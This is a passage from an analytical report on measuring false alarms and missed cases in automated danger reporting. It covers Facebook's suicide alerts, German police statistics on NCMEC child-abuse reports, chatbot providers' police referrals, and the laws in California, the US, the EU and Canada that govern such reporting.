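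Facebook would have had some trouble answering, because it had asked local responders all over the world to visit people and may not have heard back from most of them. But it could have published how often it did hear back and what those responders told it.

The little outside evidence came from police. The New York Times reviewed four police reports about Facebook's alerts and found signs that the system did not always work as intended, according to Advisory Board. Four cases out of several thousand are too few to establish an error rate. More police reports could help establish one, because they record whether officers found the person, the person's condition and what happened next. Facebook's total includes none of these details.

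Later criticism covers the same gaps. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, which dates from after Facebook became Meta in 2021, describes no public research on the scheme's accuracy, scale or effectiveness. It was still unclear what a wellness check involved, whether Facebook shared a person's location with responders, or what it did with the information afterwards. The responders seem to have been police, and critics thought the company had relied on them without reckoning with racism against Black Americans. Wellness checks may endanger some suicidal people while helping others, and a single worldwide total doesn't separate these outcomes.

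Facebook later added a note to *Under the hood* (2018), its technical account of the system, explaining that the algorithms are meant to help identify "potential" suicide and self-injury content and not to diagnose any condition. This is more careful than Zuckerberg's claim, and it makes the missing outcomes matter more, because if the software finds only potential danger, someone else has to establish whether the danger was real.

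### Child-abuse reports that reach the German police

Germany has much better figures. Internet companies report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house that also receives OpenAI's reports. NCMEC forwards the reports that concern Germany to the federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA). BKA staff decide whether each report is criminally relevant under German law and look for leads that could start an investigation.

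The table's totals for 2023 to 2025 come from BKA answers that netzpolitik.org, a German news site, printed in full in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. The article also contains the government's figures for early 2026. The numbers of relevant reports for 2023 and 2024 come from a parliamentary paper, Bundestag (2025), and the number for 2025 comes from *Keine Entwarnung*, a BKA press release of July 2026.

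| Period | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 49.6% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 220,141 | Over 100,000 | Just under half |
| January–May 2026 | 91,242 | About 55,000 | About 60% |

The number of reports has grown almost fourfold since 2020, when there were 55,635, according to a BKA chart. The relevance figures show that more than 99,000 of the reports police had to sort through in 2024 weren't about a crime under German law, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that companies became much better at finding criminals or that crime rose. Totals from NCMEC or a technology company would not have revealed how many reports fell outside German criminal law.

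The BKA's press release for 2025 gives a number only for the relevant reports. In their full report, the police acknowledge that most of what NCMEC sent that year was not criminally relevant, according to Security.NL's *Duitse politie*. The same article cites Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, as saying that companies wrongly shared 113,000 private photos, videos and chats with the German authorities. If he is counting reports, about 107,000 were relevant, which agrees with the BKA's "over 100,000". The police president wants a permanent law on detecting this material and Breyer wants no scanning, so each quotes the part of the total that supports his position.

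#### What "not criminally relevant" means

Breyer calls the irrelevant reports false alarms, and netzpolitik.org calls them false reports. The BKA's term is narrower. A company reporting under American law may have to report something that is legal in Germany. Other reports may be mistakes about an ordinary family photograph. The German count includes both kinds, so it doesn't measure how often the companies' software was wrong.

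A criminally relevant report also doesn't necessarily indicate danger. According to the BKA, minors make up about half the suspects in German cases involving sexual images of children or teenagers, often because they film themselves or forward something without thinking. A report of a single illegal picture is criminally relevant whether the sender is a 14-year-old who thought it was funny or a man who is abusing a child.

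In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the roughly 205,000 reports in 2024 led the agency to forward cases to the responsible state authorities about 16,000 times. Counting only the relevant reports, that is one forwarding for every six or seven. Officers may have merged many reports about the same person into one case, and other reports may have contained nothing that identified a suspect. Münch said that 75% of leads result in an identification and that the figure could reach 95% if internet companies had to keep records of users' IP addresses for three months.

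Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, asked the government how many of the relevant reports concerned suspects who were probably minors. The government replied that the BKA didn't know, because the state authorities investigate and the BKA has no access to what they find. So although this system is unusually well documented and has a published figure for how many reports were about a crime, the BKA has published no figure for how many led to a conviction or got a child to safety.

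#### How much the share moves

Vogtschmidt's question produced a monthly breakdown, which shows that figures from a short period can be misleading. The share of reports that were relevant was 53% in January 2026, 67% in February and 54% in May. With around 20,000 reports a month, chance alone can't explain swings of that size. Something changed in what the companies sent or in how the police sorted it, but the answer to parliament includes no explanation.

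The breakdown also complicated a political argument, though it gave both sides the same monthly numbers to argue from. An exception that let companies scan private messages in the European Union lapsed in early April 2026, and the BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. Between March and May the total fell by 24%, and the number of relevant reports, the ones police could use, fell by 36%. Measured from January, a weak month for relevant reports, the two fell by about the same proportion, 31% and 29%. In June the BKA said that it could not yet establish a specific connection with the change in the law. In July Münch said that a gap in detection had opened.

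#### Reports that people choose to send

Another BKA office, which handles illegal online content more generally, has a much higher relevance rate. It received 36,015 reports from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, most of them from three "trusted flaggers", organisations that specialise in spotting illegal posts. The office classed 30,873 (86%) as criminally relevant, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"*.

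The human specialists probably deserve some of the credit, but most of the reports were about posts on X, which anyone can read in context, and the offences were different. The specialists also apply German law from the start. The comparison suggests that knowing the recipient's law helps a sender avoid useless reports, which would matter to an American chatbot provider that reports users to police in Germany or South Korea.

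#### When the police are wrong

Police can also misjudge the material. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, June 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse images. The material was two legal YouTube videos, one apparently a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Meister wrote that the police had evidently not looked at the videos before sending the notice, and that they admitted the error only after he asked about it.

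The BKA sent this notice out. It wasn't one of the incoming reports the BKA sorts, so it doesn't invalidate the figures in the table, but it is a reason not to treat a police classification as final. A second team could check a random sample of the reports without knowing how the first had sorted them, and publish how often the two agreed. This takes little work with images, since the evidence is still available.

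### Reports that are correct and still hard to use

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed dozens of people at technology companies, police forces and NCMEC for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a study of the American part of the same system. The interviews could not produce an error rate, but they addressed whether an officer can tell from a report how urgent it is, which the German percentages do not measure.

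The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* describes the CyberTipline as enormously valuable because it leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders. But police often couldn't accurately decide which reports to investigate first, partly because many platforms submitted low-quality reports. The study called for urgent improvements before AI made the problem worse, according to The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024).

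Poor reports take time to read and can also draw investigators away from more urgent cases. If an officer has a hundred reports and can investigate ten, each vague report makes it more likely that the officer will choose the wrong ten. A sender that reports everything to be safe can therefore delay help for the child in most danger, even if each report is correct.

NCMEC, in its *In Response to Stanford Internet Observatory Cyber Policy Center’s Report*, pointed to the growing complexity of the reports and the severity of the crimes as causes, and favoured new technology throughout the process. Pfefferkorn (2024), a co-author of the Stanford study, wrote in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that several key improvements had followed by the end of July. It's hard to know how many would have happened anyway.

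Chatbot referrals already have a version of the quality problem. The file on Darren Zhou, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported, contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Asking a few dozen officers what was missing from the referrals they received would be a quick way to find out whether this is common, and it wouldn't require publishing any chats.

### Why some recipients could count

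Recipients can judge a warning better than the company that sent it, mostly because they investigate. A Lawrence official can talk to the student, and a BKA officer can open the image, while the company usually has only the information that prompted the warning. Unless somebody reports back, the company can count how many warnings it sent but usually can't tell how many were correct.

But recipients didn't always volunteer what they knew. The Lawrence data came out through a records request, and the German monthly figures through a parliamentary question. Recipients aren't neutral either. A school district that has bought monitoring software may prefer to think its alerts are useful, and police who want new powers may emphasise the criminals they could catch. The Lawrence verdicts are more convincing because they are unflattering to a product the district was paying for.

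The number of recipients also matters. Almost all NCMEC reports to Germany go through one office, which can apply one definition to more than 200,000 reports a year. Facebook's checks went to local responders around the world. Even if each had written a careful report, nobody could have added them up, and probably no two would have used the same categories.

Chatbot referrals fall somewhere between these. OpenAI reported Zhou and the Brazilian man to the FBI, and Anthropic reported the threat from South Korea to the FBI too. If most referrals go to the FBI, it could count them much as the BKA does, although it would still need to hear back from a sheriff in Florida or a police station near Seoul. Anthropic reported the San Francisco man directly to the city's police, so an FBI count would have missed him.

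Parental alerts are harder to follow up because each goes to a single family and no public office sees it. Records requests don't apply to parents, and most families wouldn't want them to. The provider could send each parent two or three optional questions a few weeks later, but the parents who reply may be the ones the alert helped or angered. An independent researcher would probably get franker answers than the company.

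### What police could record about a chat

An officer who receives an illegal image can check it against the law, and a colleague can repeat the check a year later. No one can check a message about a future shooting this way, because if no shooting happens in the following year, the police visit may have prevented one or may never have been needed.

This rules out a German-style relevance figure for most referrals, and a count of criminal charges would be no substitute. The schools faced the same difficulty, but Lawrence still produced a useful count. Its officials looked into each alert and recorded whether they found cause for concern, without waiting to learn whether the student came to harm.

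Police could do something similar after a referral. They could record whether they found the person, whether the person had a weapon or had taken steps towards an attack, whether they already knew about a threat from another source, and whether they arranged medical care or closed the matter. These are facts about the day of the visit, so recording them doesn't require a guess about the future. An officer's opinion of whether the threat was credible is also worth recording, but separately, because officers will disagree.

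Findings from one system wouldn't transfer to another. In the Lawrence, Kansas, school district, Gaggle's alerts went to school staff at a low threshold, and two-thirds were nonissues. OpenAI says it refers users to police only for an imminent and credible risk to others, so the share of its referrals that are nonissues could be much lower. It could also be higher, because planned attacks are much rarer than teenage unhappiness.

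Following up on referrals would at least be little work for OpenAI, which made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. The BKA, by comparison, receives more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC alone. A month after each referral, someone at OpenAI could phone the agency that received it and ask the same five questions. Some agencies would refuse to answer, particularly during a criminal investigation, so the company would need to publish how many answered as well as what they said.

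## What a count can show about missed cases and false alarms

If every police force told OpenAI what it found after a referral, the company could work out how many of its referrals were justified, but not how many dangerous users it had never reported. False alarms and missed cases need separate evidence, and a total such as "over 200 referrals" measures neither.

### One known number and four unknown ones

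Call a user dangerous if they would seriously hurt someone unless somebody stepped in. (Real risk is a matter of degree, but a sharp line keeps the arithmetic simple.) A referral about a dangerous user is a true alarm, and a referral about anyone else is a false alarm. Let R be the number of people referred, T the true alarms, F the false alarms, D all the dangerous users and M the dangerous users whom the company missed. Then:

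R = T + F

M = D − T

OpenAI has published a rough value for R. The other four values are unknown, and the two equations aren't enough to determine them. Readers would need two more figures, one about the people referred (such as T) and one about everyone else (such as M).

The table shows four hypothetical companies that each made 200 referrals. Positive predictive value is T divided by R, and sensitivity is T divided by D.

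| Hypothetical company | True alarms | False alarms | Dangerous users | Missed | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right, misses few | 150 | 50 | 160 | 10 | 75% | 94% |
| Usually wrong, misses most | 10 | 190 | 500 | 490 | 5% | 2% |
| Usually right, misses most | 150 | 50 | 5,000 | 4,850 | 75% | 3% |
| Usually wrong, misses none | 10 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

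If a company published only its positive predictive value (the share of its referrals that were correct), a figure of 75% wouldn't show whether it had missed 10 dangerous people or 4,850. A rise in referrals from 200 to 300 is just as ambiguous, because the extra 100 could all be true alarms, all false alarms or any mixture.

### Why a rare danger produces so many false flags

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in one quarter, 100 of them are planning violence, and an automated tool checks everybody. The tool's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 planners. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 100,000 people.

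The tool therefore flags about 100,090 people and is right about 90 of them, or roughly one in 1,100. The general formula, with p for the base rate (the share of all users who are dangerous), is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p at one in a million, better sensitivity hardly changes the result. A tool that caught all 100 planners would still flag 100,000 harmless people. Specificity matters far more. Raising it to 99.99% would cut false flags to about 10,000, and raising it to 99.9999% would cut them to about 100, at which point nearly half of all flags would be correct.

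The same tool's flags would be right much more often for a more common danger. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share of the 100 million users were truly at risk, the tool would flag 135,000 of those 150,000 people and, again, about 100,000 people who were not at risk, so 57% of its flags would be right. The accuracy of self-harm alerts would therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of referrals, even if the software detected both dangers equally well.

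### What human review has to achieve

In the violence example, human reviewers have to find 90 planners among 100,090 flagged people. Suppose they correctly refer 90% of the planners, which is 81 people, and wrongly refer 1% of the harmless users, which is 1,000 false alarms. Only 7.5% of the referrals would be right.

For at least half of the referrals to be right, the reviewers could refer no more than 81 of the 100,000 harmless people. They would have to clear 99.92% of them while still recognising nine out of ten planners. This would make them about 1,100 times as likely to refer a flagged planner as a flagged harmless user.

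The harmless users who reach reviewers are also the hardest to clear. The tool did not flag the other 99.9% of harmless users, and those it did flag presumably write much like people planning an attack. The words that triggered the flag may also mislead a reviewer who reads only that message, so review helps most when it adds new information, such as the surrounding conversation or the user's earlier behaviour.

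The workload would be manageable. At ten minutes a case, 100,090 cases take about 16,700 hours, or roughly 33 full-time reviewers for the quarter. Attention may be a bigger problem than staffing, because each reviewer would see a real planner only about once every five weeks and would correctly dismiss all the other cases.

Review also can't recover the ten planners the tool never flagged. With 90% sensitivity at both stages, the tool flags 90 of the 100 planners and review confirms 81 of them.

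### From 15 to 30 a year to over 200 in a quarter

The leaked figure for OpenAI's referrals is 15 to 30 a year as of mid-2025, and the official figure is over 200 for July to September 2026. Four quarters like that one would bring at least 800 referrals, so the annual rate seems to have grown about 27-fold if it started at 30 and about 53-fold if it started at 15.

Chance can't explain the rise from between four and eight referrals a quarter to 200. If referrals were independent events and averaged 200 a quarter, the count would usually fall between about 170 and 230. But multiplying the quarter's count by four to get an annual figure assumes that the quarter was typical. If OpenAI spent part of the summer referring people it had flagged earlier, as the Canadian minister had asked it to consider, some of the 200 referrals came from a backlog and would not recur each quarter.

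Each of the other explanations would leave a trace in a different figure.

| Explanation | How it would raise the total | Figure that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Reviewers refer cases that they used to leave at a ban | Referrals that the old and new criteria each produce from the same flagged cases |
| More users | The same share of a larger group is referred | Referrals per million users, by country |
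| Better detection | Reviewers see cases that the tools used to miss | True cases that the old and new tools each find in the same set of conversations |
| Different counting | One person produces several referrals, or new kinds of case enter the total | Number of different people referred, by type of danger |
| More danger | More users plan violence | Dangerous cases per million users, with the tools, criteria and counting rules unchanged |
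| Backlog | Reviewers refer people over old conversations | Time between each conversation and its referral |

OpenAI has confirmed that it lowered the threshold, and its published wording also became broader. In June 2025 the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The version OpenAI published in April 2026 omits "serious physical". OpenAI may only have shortened the sentence, but if reviewers take the new wording literally, a stalker who frightens someone without planning to injure them could now qualify.

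User growth explains very little of the rise in referrals. ChatGPT's weekly users have increased by about an eighth since October 2025, which alone would turn 30 referrals a year into about 34.

Better detection could have contributed much more, but the number of flags would not show how much, because a better tool can raise fewer flags, as OpenAI's new image classifier does. To measure the improvement for violence, OpenAI would have to run the old and new tools on the same conversations and have reviewers judge everything either tool flagged.

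The counting rules may change again. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that under OpenAI's November 2026 policy, repeated attempts to access or generate child abuse material could lead to reports to law enforcement. If OpenAI includes those reports in its referral count, the next total will rise even if its handling of violence stays the same.

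A 27-fold rise in attack planning within about a year would probably have been obvious to police, so greater danger is unlikely to be the main cause, though the figures could hide a smaller rise. People who once wrote their plans in a notebook may also be typing them into ChatGPT now, which would give OpenAI more dangerous users without making the world more violent.

Several causes could together explain the increase, because their effects multiply. Suppose OpenAI had an eighth more users, counted two referrals per case instead of one, found three times as many serious cases per user, and was four times as likely to refer each of them. Then referrals would rise by a factor of 1.125 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 27, enough to explain the lower estimate of the increase. The lower threshold probably accounts for the largest share, since OpenAI has confirmed it and user growth is small, but the published figures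 can't rule out that better detection contributed as much.

### Checking the cases that led to no referral

A provider can estimate how many cases its reviewers should have referred but didn't by having a second team read a random sample of the unreferred cases. The provider should mix in some referred cases so that the second team doesn't know what the first decided.

Suppose the provider has 20,000 flagged cases that it did not refer. The second team reads a random 1,000 of them and decides that five should have been referred. That is 0.5% of the sample, and 0.5% of 20,000 is 100, so the best estimate is 100 missed referrals.

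Because five is a small number, another random sample might have contained two such cases or nine. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for this chance variation, runs from about 0.16% to 1.16% of the cases, or roughly 30 to 230 missed referrals. Even if the second team found no errors, up to about 60 could remain among the 20,000. A sample of 4,000 with 20 errors would give the same best estimate of 100, but with a narrower interval of about 60 to 155. The provider could also read more of the close calls and fewer of the obvious novels, and weight the results accordingly.

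Which cases an audit samples matters as much as how many. An audit of dismissed cases alone would have missed Jesse Van Rootselaar, the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because OpenAI banned her account instead of dismissing the case. An audit therefore has to sample from all flagged cases that did not lead to a referral, including those that ended in a ban.

The second team can also be wrong. According to The Decoder, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed Van Rootselaar's messages and disagreed about whether to call the police. A different group might have disagreed too. An audit would be more convincing if several people judged each case separately and the provider published how often they agreed.

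A missed referral is a case that met the criteria for referral but was not referred, so 100 missed referrals would not mean 100 missed attackers. If police found real cause for concern in half of the referrals the company did make, the 100 missed ones might include 50 dangerous people, though probably fewer, because many of the missed cases would have been close calls.

#### Conversations that no tool flagged

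An audit of flagged cases gives no information about conversations that never reached a reviewer. Randomly sampling those conversations would be enormously intrusive and reveal very little. In the earlier example, the tool failed to flag ten planners among about 99.9 million other users, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about ten million people to expect to find one.

Testing with planted conversations is cheaper. A provider could commission such tests of its violence-detection tools, like the tests of the parental alerts, though a real attacker may write quite differently from a tester.

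A provider can also start from crimes and check whether its tools had flagged the people involved. Suppose police, without the provider's help, identify 40 people who had discussed a planned attack with its chatbot. If the provider's tools had flagged 30 of the 40, the tools' sensitivity for that group was 75%. The result might not hold for other dangerous users, since police tend to find people who told a friend, bought a weapon or went through with an attack. Still, this is one of the few checks that use real cases. OpenAI could begin by saying whether its tools flagged Van Rootselaar's second account.

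### Outcomes known only for the people reported

An audit compares one reviewer's judgement with another's. It would be better to compare reviewers' judgements with what users went on to do, but the police investigate very few people whom the provider didn't report. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whose outcomes are observed.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail, an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), whose work it draws on throughout this part of the paper. A court can find out whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but not whether a defendant it kept in jail would have. A closer parallel to chatbots is the child-abuse hotline in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), where the outcome is known only if a call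 screener decides the case deserves investigation.

Doctors have the same difficulty when they give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces medical work on this "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

The bias can make a provider look perfect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flagged users are dangerous, and that the provider's reviewers refer 200 users to the police, including 80 of the dangerous ones. The true sensitivity is 80%. But the police have findings only on those 200, so the provider has reported every dangerous user in the findings, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%, as it would if the reviewers had referred only eight of the dangerous users.

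A tool trained on police findings has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem in terms of probability. The provider wants to know P(dangerous | chat), the chance that someone who writes a given chat is dangerous. Police findings provide only P(dangerous | chat, referred), the chance that the writer is dangerous given that a reviewer also found the chat alarming enough to refer. If reviewers always clear chats that look like fiction, the training data will never include a dangerous person who pretended to be writing a novel.

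The 2018 paper proposes learning from the experts' own decisions when they are very confident, and from outcomes in other cases. This would fill some of the gaps, but it can't correct an error that all the reviewers share. If every reviewer wrongly trusted the novelists, the tool would learn the same error.

Without further assumptions, statistics can often give only a range. If no outcomes are known for 20,000 cases, the number of dangerous people could be anywhere from zero to 20,000. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under two conditions. Among cases that look alike in the records, whether anyone learns the outcome must be unrelated to the outcome itself, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being followed up.

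Referrals meet neither condition. Reviewers choose people because they seem dangerous, sometimes for reasons that no database records, and some kinds of case never lead to a referral. A random audit meets both conditions because it selects cases by chance and could select any of them. But it provides only a second reviewer's opinion of each case, not the outcome.

Randomised trials also make these problems easier to address, according to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on a method that its developers applied to criminal justice. A provider should not decide at random whether to report someone who seems about to kill, but it could randomly assign some borderline cases to a second investigator. It could then compare how often cases with and without the second review led to referrals that police considered useful.

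### A prevented attack looks like a false alarm

When no attack follows a police visit, nobody can tell whether the visit prevented one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this the problem of intervention effects and treats it separately from selective labels, because it remains even when someone follows up every case. Follow-up can show what happened after a decision, but not what would have happened after a different one.

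One example is Darren Zhou, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his case in an incident database, concludes that the intervention "plausibly prevented harm". The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim, since his guilty plea can't establish whether he would have killed anyone.

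Whether an attack follows a referral doesn't show whether the referral was correct. If a provider counts a referral as correct whenever no attack follows, every visit to a harmless person counts as a success. If it counts a referral as correct only when an attack follows, its positive predictive value would be zero even if its referrals had prevented every attack.

Decisions not to refer are also hard to judge by their outcomes. If the Texas teenager whom OpenAI didn't report has hurt nobody, the decision may have been right, or a parent may have prevented harm by locking the gun away.

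Police findings from the day of the visit avoid this problem, but arrests and charges add another. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that the gap between who commits crimes and who gets arrested isn't random. Counting many referrals would tend to cancel out random errors, but not systematic ones. If Florida prosecutes written threats that another place would ignore, referrals to Florida will look more accurate however many cases the provider counts.

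### When a higher hit rate misleads

Once a provider publishes how often police confirm its referrals, people will compare those hit rates between countries, age groups and companies. Research on police searches shows that a lower hit rate does not necessarily mean a lower threshold.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers. The gap wrongly suggests that officers apply a lower threshold to black drivers.

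The driver example also applies to the flagged users of two chatbots. Both companies could refer everyone with at least a 10% chance of violence, yet police could confirm 75% of one company's referrals and 50% of the other's. The second company's rate would be lower because its dangerous users were harder to tell apart from people who only sounded dangerous, but a reader would probably conclude that the company was careless.

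This is called infra-marginality, because a hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. It can hide the direction of a bias. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. Red drivers face the lower threshold in one situation (30% against 35%), and blue drivers do in the other (25% against 30%). Because the search rates and hit rates are the same in both, they can't show which group faces the lower threshold. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) adds that comparing hit rates can also miss real discrimination.

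Simoiu and colleagues address this with a "threshold test", which uses data from many police departments to estimate the thresholds and the spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest departments in North Carolina and found that the problem occurs in practice. OpenAI's numbers are much too small for this test. If 200 referrals were divided evenly among ten countries, each country would have only 20.

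More simply, a provider could mark its closest decisions when it makes them. Suppose police find cause for concern in 100 of 200 referrals, a hit rate of 50%. They find it in five of the 50 closest decisions and 95 of the other 150. Raising the threshold enough to drop those 50 referrals would spare 45 people a mistaken visit and miss five who needed one. This trade-off can't be seen from the overall hit rate, and whether it is a good one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

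### The smallest useful set of figures

Five figures would be enough to expose both kinds of error. The example is again hypothetical.

| Figure | Example | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Different people referred, with the number of users and the criteria in force | 200 | Volume |
| Police replies, and what officers found at the time | 150 replies: 60 with cause for concern, 75 without, 15 unclear | False alarms |
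| Flagged people not referred, including those banned | 20,000 | Size of the group in which reviewers could have missed someone |
| Random re-review of that group | 1,000 read, 5 that the company should have referred | Cases that reviewers missed |
| Attackers and plotters whom police found in other ways, and how many the tools had flagged | 4 found, 3 flagged | Cases that the tools missed |

Police found cause for concern in 60 of the 200 referrals. If all 65 unclear or unanswered cases were also justified, the total would be 125. So between 30% and about 63% of the referrals were justified, and between 75 and 140 were false alarms. The range is wide mostly because 50 agencies didn't reply, but even at its upper end, the company was wrong in more than a third of cases.

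The re-review suggests that the company failed to refer about 100 people who met its criteria, with a range of 30 to 230. If its 200 referrals all met the criteria, it referred about two-thirds of the flagged people it should have, with a range of 47% to 87% due to sampling error. The last row includes only four people, too few to reliably estimate the share that the tools flagged, but several reports together would include more cases.

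If the criteria change during a reporting period, the company would need to give each figure separately for the time before and after the change. It would also need to keep the same definitions from one report to the next, or explain any change and recalculate the old figures.

Nearly the same set would work for parental alerts. The provider would report how many teenagers had a linked parent, ask parents instead of police what they found, and have a second team re-read a sample of flagged conversations that produced no alert. Self-harm is common enough that this sample would probably contain more than five errors, which would make the estimate of missed cases more precise.

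## Laws that require figures, and the dispute over publishing more

No law covered here would make a provider publish all five figures set out above. California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that ChatGPT probably qualifies. American federal law and the European Union's Digital Services Act deal with warnings to the authorities about danger to life, but both predate ChatGPT. A Canadian bill would require a count of referrals.

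| Law | Status | Escalations it requires | What it requires someone to count | Who receives the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force since January 2026; reports start on 1 July 2027 | None | Crisis-service notices shown to users | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts them online |
| Adam's Law, California | Signed in September 2026; main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Notice to a parent after known serious self-harm or death. For an imminent threat, notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline | Nothing, but large operators need an audit by 2029 | Summaries of the audit go to the attorney general and the public |
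| Stored Communications Act, United States | In force | None; it permits emergency disclosures | Accounts whose data the Department of Justice received in emergencies | Two committees of Congress, every year |
| Digital Services Act, European Union | In force; its reach over chatbots is uncertain | Notice to the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Error indicators for automated moderation, but not the notices themselves | The public, at least once a year |
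| Bill C-34, Canada | Proposed in June 2026; no start date | None | Notices to police | The regulator and the public |

### California

California's SB 243 will probably produce the first official count. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires each operator to report annually how many "crisis service provider referral" notifications it issued in the previous calendar year. These notifications show the user a hotline or similar service, without alerting the police or anyone else to the conversation.

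The report may contain only that number and a description of the company's protocols, so a company that wanted to publish figures on its parental alerts would have to do so elsewhere. The number will also be hard to interpret. One person may see the same notice ten times in an evening, and it is unclear from the text whether operators should count notices worldwide or only in California. A company's number will be higher if its chatbot offers hotlines to people who don't need them, as ChatGPT did in most of its replies about ADHD in Common Sense Media's tests.

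An earlier version of the bill would have led to more informative reports. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in what users wrote and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. If lawmakers had kept the count of detections and added the count of notices, readers could have seen how often a company detected suicidal thoughts without giving the user a notice.

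Adam's Law deals with parental alerts directly. *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the law's authors, describes "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker. If an operator determines that a child poses a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify the parent, if the accounts are linked, or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. A company could therefore comply by installing a helpline button, without ever alerting a parent.

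The law requires the operator to notify a parent, where practicable, only once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations. It does not require the operator to alert a parent or the police about a child who threatens other people.

Two details would still improve on what OpenAI has published. An operator that alerts a parent must also tell the child, which OpenAI does not commit to on its help page. The operator also has no duty to alert a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, as it might have for Amara, the invented 14-year-old with a violent father.

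Adam's Law does not require operators to count their alerts, but it does require them to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after an alert, which would let an auditor check whether the alert was justified. If no alert went out, the same duty applies only when the operator learns of a death or serious self-harm. Auditors may therefore find it easier to examine false alarms than missed cases.

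California lawmakers have also considered a bill that would make a chatbot stop replying after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had read it and documented what to do, according to a State Assembly analysis. Operators would report on this every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention. If those reports included the moderators' decisions, they would show much more than a count of hotline notices does.

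### American federal law

The Stored Communications Act (18 U.S.C. 2702) generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from disclosing them. One exception lets a company disclose them to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbot conversations, though OpenAI cited an American law on stored communications when it asked a judge to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed.

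If the Act applies, it limits how low a provider can set its threshold. A company that sent police a chat about a vague or distant danger could be breaking the law. That may be one reason OpenAI reserves referrals for imminent threats.

Since 2006, the Act has also required the attorney general to report every year to the House and Senate judiciary committees. The report must give the number of accounts whose contents the Department of Justice received under the emergency exception. It must also summarise the basis for disclosure in cases where the department closed the investigation without criminal charges. These summaries are the closest thing in any of these laws to an official record of false alarms, although some people who were never charged were still dangerous.

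The FBI is part of the Department of Justice, so the count could include the cases of Darren Zhou, the Brazilian man and the South Korean man. It would leave out the man whom Anthropic reported to the San Francisco police. The count would also combine chatbot cases with disclosures from email services and social networks. It would not separate referrals from data that companies hand over at an agent's request. Alerts to parents would not appear, because the exception covers only disclosures to government. The Act does not require the department to publish the report.

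### The European Union

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act goes further by requiring warnings. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person. If the service can't tell which country that is, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is based.

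The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act does not mention chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A saved chat history seems to fit that description, since the user typed part of it and wants to keep it. But the chatbot wrote the rest, and storage is only a small part of what the service does. OpenAI's EU transparency report covers ChatGPT, which suggests the company accepts that at least some of the Act applies, but this doesn't settle whether Article 18 does.

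Article 18's threshold is suspicion, which is lower than the "imminent and credible risk" that OpenAI uses. If the article applies, OpenAI may have to report some European users whom it would only ban elsewhere. It would not have to report people who are a danger only to themselves, because the duty concerns crimes.

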